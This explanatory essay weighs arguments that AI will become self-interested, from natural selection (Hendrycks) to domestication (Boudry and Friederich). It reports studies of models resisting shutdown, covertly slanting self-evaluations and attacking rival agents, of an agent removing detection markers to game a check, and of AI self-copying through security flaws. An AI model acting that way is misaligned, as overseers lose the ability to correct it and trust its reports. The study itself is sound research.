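# Human Self-Interest as a Guide to Conflict Between Humans and AI

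## The argument and its terms

Many predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that because people look after their own interests and fight over land, money and power when those interests clash, machines as capable as people will presumably do the same. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry collects several versions of this argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent relative. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects AI to become the "alpha predator". Other writers point to what happened to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Each comparison uses an evolved creature to predict how a machine will behave, and Boudry thinks this is the mistake. Whether he is right depends on what makes people self-interested and whether anything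 in how AI systems are made would have the same effect.

### The inference step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans pursue their own interests.
2. Beings that pursue their own interests come into conflict when those interests clash.
3. Advanced AI will be a being of this kind.
4. So humans and advanced AI will come into conflict.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion, since someone still has to show that human and AI interests will in fact clash. "Conflict" is also a loose word. In a conflict of interests, one side's gain is the other's loss, but many such conflicts are settled by bargaining or taking turns.

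Premise 1 puts humans on one side of the clash, which few people would dispute. The larger problem is that it also tends to serve, implicitly, as the evidence for premise 3. The reasoning is that humans are intelligent and self-interested, advanced AI will be intelligent, and therefore advanced AI will be self-interested.

Some of the people most worried about AI reject that step. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity. A page on its website, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, discusses bad arguments for that conclusion, including the argument that AIs will resent their unpaid work and take revenge. According to the page, vengefulness depends on particular circuitry in human brains, and a machine can be highly intelligent without that circuitry. The page compares the mistake to old pulp magazine covers that showed bug-eyed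 aliens carrying off beautiful women, and suggests that the illustrators imagined themselves in the alien's place and gave it their own tastes.

Premise 3 therefore needs a reason of its own, and there are three on offer:

- **Selection.** The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures.
- **Means-end reasoning.** Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that a system with almost any final goal (something it pursues for its own sake) would adopt survival and resources as instrumental goals (things it pursues only as means), a thesis known as instrumental convergence.
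- **Learning from humans.** Today's leading systems learn from an enormous mass of human writing, and they may pick up human self-interest along with human grammar.

### What makes an analogy strong

An argument from people to machines is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments. Two things are known to be alike in certain respects, and the first has a further feature, so we infer that the second has that feature or a similar one. Here the first is humanity, the second is advanced AI, and the further feature is self-interest.

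Good and bad arguments both fit this form. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and rotate, and that several have moons, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that they might also have inhabitants. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. He noted that mountains on Earth catch the sun in the same way and concluded that the moon has mountains. Galileo's argument is better, even though Reid listed more similarities, because sunlight falling on high ground produces the same effect on the moon as on Earth.

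Adding more similarities does not fix an argument like Reid's, because a similarity can be real and still be irrelevant to the prediction. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but we should not expect congruent line segments to do so.

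Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, concluded that the shared features must be causally related to the predicted one. Paul Bartha's later, looser version requires a clear connection between them in the known case, some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it. The encyclopedia favors Bartha's version and gives a good counterexample to Hesse's. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning and laboratory electricity agreed in twelve other respects, though he knew of no cause connecting those twelve to attraction by points. But Franklin's two phenomena agreed in everything he could compare. Humans and AI systems differ in many known ways, including how they came to exist, so Franklin's example doesn't justify arguing from humans to AI without a known causal connection.

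Applying the test to AI requires knowing what causes self-interest in people. People and AI systems both use language, make plans and solve problems, but these shared abilities don't explain why people care about staying alive. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the usual evolutionary explanation, which is that an instinct for self-preservation and for gathering resources increases the number of descendants an organism and its relatives leave in virtually all circumstances. Anyone who argues from humans to AI has to show that the same cause, or a different one with the same result, operates in AI.

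The three reasons for premise 3 give different results under this test. Selection is a full analogy, and it works only if the process that shaped humans also shapes AI. Means-end reasoning hardly depends on the human case, because it is a general claim about agents with goals, and people are just one instance. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* shows how it could lead to conflict without any human-like motive. A system that tries to maximise some quantity has reason to control whatever gives it leverage, which sets it against everyone else who needs resources, unless its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future. The third reason is learning from human writing, in which the AI would copy self-interest directly from humans.

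A common reply to the whole argument is that AI systems did not evolve and so have no reason to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich attribute this reply to the researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. It is a good reply to the argument from selection, at least until someone shows that AI systems do evolve in the relevant way, but it does not address the arguments based on means-end reasoning or learning from humans.

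### Language models, agents and personas

Most of the evidence about AI in this debate comes from language models. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain that a language model takes a sequence of words or word fragments, assigns a probability to each possible next one, and produces whole passages by repeating that step. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers have it predict continuations across a vast collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust how it responds in conversation by reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful ones. A persona is the character that a model presents and acts from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.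 *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says that researchers leave the word vague, and associates it with the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. In AI this usually means a language model with tools, such as access to email, files or other software.

### Three kinds of self-interest

Self-interest is an agent's concern for what benefits itself, regardless of the effect on others. An AI system can appear self-interested for different reasons. In *Justice After Identity*, a paper on whether language models could give impartial advice about fairness, Neuman (2026) distinguishes three things that a reader of a model's output might easily confuse.

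Simulated self-interest is output written as though the system wanted to survive or gain. Marks and colleagues give an example from a model that had only been pretrained. It continued a story about two former colleagues by having the man write the woman a lukewarm reference for a job he secretly wanted himself. The self-interest there belongs to a character. Shanahan and colleagues hold that this is also true when the character is an AI talking about itself, and write that a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act *for itself*". Science fiction is full of machines that attack people to protect themselves, so a model with a suitable prompt will play one.

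Instrumental self-preservation means staying in operation to serve some other goal, which a human may have assigned. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets recent experiments as showing that self-preserving behaviour can appear as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit in a system with enough tools and enough awareness of its situation. It does not take them to demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's.

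Self-concern means valuing one's own existence for its own sake, as a being with experiences might. Neuman holds that behavioural research can investigate simulated self-interest and instrumental self-preservation but cannot establish self-concern, because a system without experiences might say and do whatever a system with them would. It is also unclear whose existence would be at stake. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over what a model's "I" refers to, given that one model computes many characters. A plea against deletion could concern the Assistant persona, the stored model or a single running copy.

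### Two senses of selfishness

People can act from self-interest without being selfish, as when they eat lunch, but eating a colleague's lunch is selfish. Ordinary usage does not clearly distinguish the two. Kraut, in an encyclopedia entry on altruism, applies both words to behaviour that comes solely from a desire to benefit oneself. For predicting conflict, it is more useful to define selfishness narrowly, as the motive of putting one's own benefit above that of others when the two conflict.

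Biologists use "selfish" and "altruistic" without reference to motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that they classify an action by its effect on reproductive fitness, the expected number of offspring. It adds that some of the most interesting altruists are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. Richard Dawkins applied this usage to genes. In the evolutionary sense, then, selfishness is a trait's tendency to spread copies of itself at others' expense.

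Something can be selfish in one of these senses without being selfish in the other. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe cocker spaniels' genes as using floppy ears and fluffy fur to manipulate breeders into copying them, though the spaniel itself need not be selfish at all. An argument that begins with selection favouring "selfish" traits and ends with machines that put themselves first therefore needs a further premise linking the two senses. For AI, they suggest a definition based on motive. A system that understands its own situation is selfish to the extent that its continued existence is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. A chess program does not qualify, because it has no conception of what it is.

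### One objection, read five ways

Suppose a hospital uses a language-model agent to schedule appointments, and a manager tells it that a newer system will replace it on Friday. The agent objects that it has learned the doctors' habits, that it has forty rebookings half finished, and that patients will suffer in the changeover.

Such an objection is easy to produce. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single-exchange examples to oppose replacement by citing lost context, working relationships and unfinished work, then tested in 36 longer scenarios. A judge scored one of the resulting conversations 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, finding clear advocacy but no refusal or deception. Models without this training also object. In *SurvAIval* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had a simulated human give 15 models decisions about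 themselves, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass their work to a replacement. The models resisted in 26.4% of episodes. They appealed to their own fate in 37% of those episodes, to their task in 30% and to the needs of other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real one, so what a model does when circumstances change is more informative.

If the scheduler's self-interest is **simulated**, its next move depends on the story it is continuing. Shanahan and colleagues describe asking a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the final answer is regenerated, the model sometimes names a different object, because it had never settled on one. If the scheduler's reply is regenerated, some versions should similarly accept replacement gracefully, though post-training may reduce this variation. Changing the story's genre should also change the scheduler's plea.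 *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. This evidence is only suggestive, because the percentages would fit as few as six trials per condition, the five other models in the same comparison never attacked, and an agent that cared about real consequences would also have less reason to attack in a game. A simulated motive can still cause harm, since a scheduler with the necessary tools may carry out sabotage if that is what comes next in the story.

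If the scheduler is engaged in **instrumental self-preservation**, it objects to being replaced only because the appointments might not get rebooked. Once it learns that the newer system has the doctors' habits on file and will finish the rebookings, it has no reason left to object, even to its own deletion. If there is no working replacement, it has reason to stall the handover as well as argue against it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they made the work less likely to fail without the agent, resistance that cited the task fell by about half, to roughly 6% of episodes, while resistance that cited the agent's own fate did not change. In another pair of scenarios, they asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes in one scenario and 54% in the other, where the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

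If the scheduler has **self-concern**, it should still object after being reassured about the appointments, but object less if offered archiving instead of deletion. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, resistance that cited its own fate dropped from 10% of episodes to 3%, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%. A model playing a character who fears death would respond in the same way, as would a system that had survival as a goal but no experiences, so the result does not establish self-concern. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published a month before their study, was more doubtful. It examined two earlier experiments and concluded that the evidence could not yet distinguish instrumental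 self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed that doubt by changing one pressure at a time.

A **selfish motive** becomes visible when what benefits the model conflicts with what benefits other people. If the scheduler were convinced that patients would be seen sooner under the new system, a self-interested but unselfish model might say that it would rather stay, and then help with the move. A selfish one would keep arguing or shade the evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when agents were asked to evaluate themselves or advise on whether they should be kept, those that resisted did so covertly in 65% of cases, for instance by slanting the recommendation. We would expect this from a selfish motive, although an agent might do the same if it were convinced that its task depended on its being kept.

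Selfishness in the **evolutionary** sense concerns how behaviors spread across later versions of the scheduler, not what the current one will say next. Which behaviors spread depends on who chooses between systems and what they choose for. If managers who hear a good plea tend to keep the system, and developers build new systems from the ones that stayed in service, pleading will spread even if no model ever wanted anything. If managers find the pleading tiresome and switch to a product that pleads less, it will die out.

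## Natural selection as a source of selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the reasoning about pleading schedulers to AI in general and expects a bad outcome. He thinks competition will lead firms and governments to keep the systems best at avoiding replacement, and that evolution will then make machines selfish, roughly as it did animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI has so far evolved much as dogs did, with people deciding which individuals breed, and that many dog breeds are the opposite of selfish.

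### When natural selection applies

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable.

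The list includes nothing about genes or living things, and Hendrycks applies it to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites stopped working in it, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use belong to a variant that spreads 10% faster per round than the others, where a round is the time people take to replace old agents with new ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of the variant to all other agents by 1.1. After 50 rounds, the ratio rises from 1:99 to about 117:99, and the variant makes up about 54% of the population.

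Now suppose that people test the agents every round and discard a fraction *d* of the variant. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *d*) each round, which is less than 1 if *d* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the testers catch 5% of the variant, it still grows, but only to about 8% of the population by round 50. If they catch 15%, it falls to about 0.04%. If the testers also discard 5% of the harmless agents by mistake, they have to catch about 14% of the variant before its share shrinks. The arithmetic is the same whether the variant spreads because it does better work or because it is awkward to switch off.

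A more general version is the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as evidence that Darwinian reasoning doesn't depend on biology:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is some trait, *w* is an individual's fitness, and both E and a bar mark an average over the population. The covariance term is the effect of selection, which raises the average of the trait if individuals with more of it leave more descendants. In the example, selection adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the variant's 1% in the first round. The other term covers changes between parent and offspring. In animals these are mostly random mutations, but AI developers change their systems on purpose, so they can influence both terms. Much of the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is about how much control that gives them.

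### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different AI systems, because a company, an army and a household want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs. And people will adopt some systems far more widely than others. These conditions are easy to meet, and by his own account car designs and musical genres meet them too. He worries about AI in particular because AI agents can act in the world and he expects selection among them to be fast and intense.

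The intensity comes from competition. In his scenario, companies give their agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company substitutes "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may behave like the others most of the time, but it can also break the law when that is profitable, so it tends to do better and spread. Competition also erodes human oversight. After months without anyone needing to correct an agent, paying someone to check its decisions looks wasteful, and a company that keeps checking falls behind. Governments competing with each other face similar pressure.

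Hendrycks thinks a milder version of this has already happened. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers later gave up that transparency for the better performance of deep learning, in which a system learns its own methods from data.

He uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, which involves no motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. They don't need to understand genes to do this, and by one estimate it accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. For AI, he compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People will switch off the easy one more often, so the difficult one is more likely to persist and shape what comes later.

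Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, even if it has no idea what a human is. A steam drill that replaced workers would also be selfish by that standard. So AI could become steadily more "selfish" in his sense without any system starting to put itself first. His more alarming predictions, such as agents that deliberately manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, require a selfish motive or at least some goal that the manipulation serves.

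Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation, and Hendrycks asks whether the same mechanisms would protect people from AI. Animals help those who are likely to return the favour, but he thinks AIs far more capable than us would have about as little reason to trade favours with us as we have to trade them with ravens. Animals also help their relatives when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. AIs will be much more closely related to each other than to humans, so this mechanism would lead them to favour each other. Competition between groups can reward self-sacrifice within a group, but it tends to make groups hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzee groups are.

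Hendrycks doubts that deliberately selecting against selfish agents will be enough, partly because a selfish agent can still pass the tests used to select. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that made its cars run cleanly during official emissions tests and pollute more on the road. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because many aggressive people behave well when they might get caught. An AI agent that behaved well only when it might get caught would lower *d* for itself.

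Hendrycks also thinks that competition would undo the selection. A company that discards the faster-spreading variant gives up its advantage, and other companies may not follow. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to remove it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and redesign it to be more secure. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. He is happy to call it natural selection when people choose AI systems under competitive pressure, which already describes nearly all industrial AI development. He grants that natural selection would be weak if AI systems adapted slowly, there were few of them, or competition were slight, and that unprecedented global coordination could stop it.

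### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. They think Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI will undergo it, but then predicts selfishness, which we would expect from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. They grant Hendrycks's point that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology, but think it is crucial for predicting how AI will behave.

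They make this more precise using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. This lets us ask how closely a population resembles the clearest cases of evolution by natural selection along several dimensions, rather than simply whether it evolves that way. In the clearest cases, offspring are very reliable but imperfect copies of their parents, variations are small, and success depends on an individual's own features. Cells growing inside a body are a marginal case because their survival does not depend on fitness. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they replicate without varying.

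AI differs from the clearest cases of natural selection because developers can redesign a system from scratch and borrow freely from one another, which tangles lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as a result. This part of the reply is weak, because bacteria also borrow genes from other lineages and evolve very effectively. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares how AI could borrow code to how bacteria pick up antibiotic resistance. A language model might even work out which functions it needs to survive and then find the code for them.

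Boudry and Friederich put more weight on whether intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can direct variation, by making changes whose effects they partly understand, and selection, by deciding which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more important. They call evolution under this kind of control domestication, and their criterion for it is whether people control reproduction. *The Concepts of “Domestication” and “Artificial Selection”* traces this criterion to the nineteenth century. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since models like GPT-4 did not produce their successors by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of themselves.

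Under domestication, the fittest individual is the one the breeder prefers. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least prevent them from breeding, so in most breeds aggression lowers fitness. Breeders of fighting dogs have successfully selected for aggression instead. Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" does not mean safe. A weapon that an army had bred to be lethal would also be domesticated.

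The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His team offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and bred only from the tamest. In later years, they selected no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, reported in 1999 that 18% of the tenth generation reached the top class, the foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. This rose to 35% by the twentieth generation, and to 70 to 80% by the time she wrote. The team also bred a separate line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became very aggressive.

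Belyaev's foxes support Boudry and Friederich's argument. Intense competition to reproduce produced animals that liked people, because liking people was how a fox got to reproduce. But some of the foxes also developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which nobody had selected for. Kathryn Lord and colleagues also later traced the founding animals to Canadian fur farms that already had some tame and spotted foxes, so Belyaev did not start from wild animals, and selection for tameness may not explain all of the side effects.

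Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with a good understanding of its situation would try to subvert its own domestication, for example by hiding its selfishness from its developers. But such an AI is already selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, each of many generations would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

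They also deny that competition always makes technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about crashes and regulators investigate them. Pan Am had serious security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and the legal settlements that followed helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is much harder to understand, but point out that breeders also worked without understanding for most of history, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. They take this to mean that AI may be hard to control, but not that selection will favour selfishness.

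Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, we should expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They doubt that AI would automatically go feral if it escaped human control, since a very intelligent system would probably plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

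### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, recognises this as his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI under different names, but he disagrees with them about how secure the breeder's control is.

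In Tierra, one of the paper's examples of ecosystem evolution, programs evolved without a breeder selecting them. The biologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990 as a population of small programs that copied themselves inside a computer's memory. He wrote the first one in 80 instructions. Copying errors introduced variation, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Their shorter length made them quicker to copy, but they couldn't reproduce alone. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that took over a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves.

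Ray had not tried to produce any of this, and the programs had no goals. Tierra is good evidence that selfishness in the evolutionary sense appears readily in software when nobody is choosing what survives. Both sides already accept that, so the experiment supports Hendrycks only if commercial AI resembles Tierra more than a fox farm, where breeders choose which animals reproduce.

Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced this system in 2025. It kept an archive of coding agents. In each round it picked an agent, had a language model rewrite the agent's code, tested the new version on programming problems, and added it to the archive if it still worked. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from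 about 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. Only the code around the language model evolved.

Boudry replies that humans chose those benchmarks and that the scores largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario. But the breeders didn't always get what they wanted. In a separate run, Zhang's team tried to reduce how often the agents falsely claimed to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the team's software used to detect such claims. This fits Hendrycks's warning that selection rewards passing the test.

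### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders mostly select for traits like coat colour and milk, which make little difference to how easy the animal is to control, whereas AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity. Müller and colleagues consider this difference the main flaw in the domestication analogy. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that selecting for cognitive capacity means "closing the very gap that enables human control".

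The foxes are a partial answer, since Belyaev selected them for controllability but did not also try to make them smarter than himself. Boudry relies instead on chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He concludes that a desire for dominance does not come with intelligence and has to arise from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

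Chess programs show that a system can excel in one field without wanting power. They are less useful as evidence about agents that can use email, write software and understand how developers test them. Boudry and Friederich themselves distinguish chess programs from systems with that kind of understanding, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build the latter.

### When there are many breeders

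Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication because many parties, rather than a single breeder, may shape a model. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy and modify the model. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever keeps people engaged, and criminals may select for whatever gets past filters.

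Boudry answers that thousands of people with different tastes are still breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan. He argues that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on any single type, including a selfish one. A system bred to be addictive may well do harm, as cigarettes do, but he attributes both harms to human greed.

His argument about variety works only if the breeders want different things. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when there is only one selection pressure. Each run had 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with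 five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens per problem, about the average at the start, lost 210 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round. A control condition removed two agents at random each round, to show what the rewriting would do without selection.

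| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each condition. The changes under random removal were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may push prompts towards longer and more careful work. The collapse under the token charge is more striking because selection had to overcome any such tendency. Prompts in that market came to include lines like "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

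The model is more accurate when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy as a side effect, even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. Floppy ears may have come with tameness in the foxes in much the same way. The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they did not know how the market paid them and had no memory of earlier rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the outcome was agents that keep their costs low and give useless answers, which resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

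Each side can use this result. The same starting population went in opposite directions depending on what the market charged for, as Boudry and Friederich would predict. But one of those directions was bad for customers and nobody chose it, which is closer to Hendrycks's view. Real customers would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice a slightly careless legal summary, and as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, most real AI systems have some cost or limit on tokens. The comparison with airlines also fails for errors that customers miss, because passengers find out about crashes.

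### Tests that select for evasion

Müller and colleagues also object that once AI has begun to evolve, anything less than completely effective control gives an advantage to whatever can get around it, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, and expects that it would be very hard to stamp out.

An incident in Avida, another world of self-copying programs, suggests that a breeder can also face this problem. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study evolution without letting mutations speed up copying. Whenever a mutant appeared, his software paused to run it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

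*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes the experiment. Because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Programs evolved that used their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and then copied faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

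This is direct evidence for Müller and colleagues' point, and it also weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge that the appeal to deception is circular. Avida's programs are short lists of instructions with no aims to hide, yet they evolved to behave differently under test because the test removed the ones that didn't. However, these programs copied themselves, which puts Avida somewhere between a farm and an ecosystem, and an attentive person eventually found a test that worked.

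Evasion can also make testing look more successful than it is. Suppose the fast-spreading variant from earlier makes up 1% of the population, and testers catch 15% of it each round. One in a thousand of its members behaves better under test, so the testers catch only 7% of that strain. The ordinary strain then shrinks by 6.5% a round relative to harmless agents, while the evasive one grows by 2.3%. The variant as a whole shrinks for almost 90 rounds, to about 0.01% of all agents, and the testers would reasonably think they had won. But by about round 500, the evasive strain makes up half the population. If the testers raised their catch rate for that strain from 7% to 10% at any point, it would start to shrink.

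Boudry doubts that today's language models are deceptive. He thinks they produce deceptive text because they continue stories that people might have written, and that deception lowers their fitness because AI companies retrain models when they find it. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a moth's deceptive wing pattern affects how many copies of its genes survive, but nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive.

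These two replies are hard to reconcile. If companies retrain or replace models they catch deceiving people, a model's success at deception does affect which traits carry over into the next version. The retraining selects against deception the companies detect. Whether it also selects for deception they miss depends on how good their tests are, as it did for Ofria.

### The July exchange

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a comment published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but calls Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view of how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published with the comment, they answer that the worst outcomes include the collapse of human society, so governments should act before the science is certain. Boudry distrusts this kind of precaution because it tends to leave out what people lose by doing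 without a technology. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and so caused many deaths from air pollution. He allows that a narrower precautionary rule might make sense for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

They argue more specifically that human-controlled breeding can also go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in every 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Boudry correctly says that breeders judged dogs by outward behaviour for thousands of years, but a widely used model can harm many more people at once than a bad dog can, because it can make the same mistake everywhere it is used.

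Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that a system able to copy itself with heritable variations no longer needs a breeder. These experiments seem to be their best evidence that an ecosystem scenario is possible soon. They do not show that one has begun, because a single act of copying involves no competition between variants over generations.

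In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter PNAS published a week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulators. They propose that anyone assessing an AI system should ask how evolvable the whole arrangement around it is, as well as what the model can do.

The participants agree more on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, with which Szathmáry is affiliated, says that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose.

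He does not expect that to be the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry himself mentions one exception, that our ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction, but he thinks the comparison fails because those animals had nothing intelligent on their side, whereas people facing feral AI would have domesticated AI to help them. That defense would require the domesticated systems to be about as capable as the feral ones and to remain domesticated.

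## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Even a thoroughly domesticated AI may have a reason to stop people from switching it off before it finishes its work. This reason does not depend on natural selection. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and gather resources.

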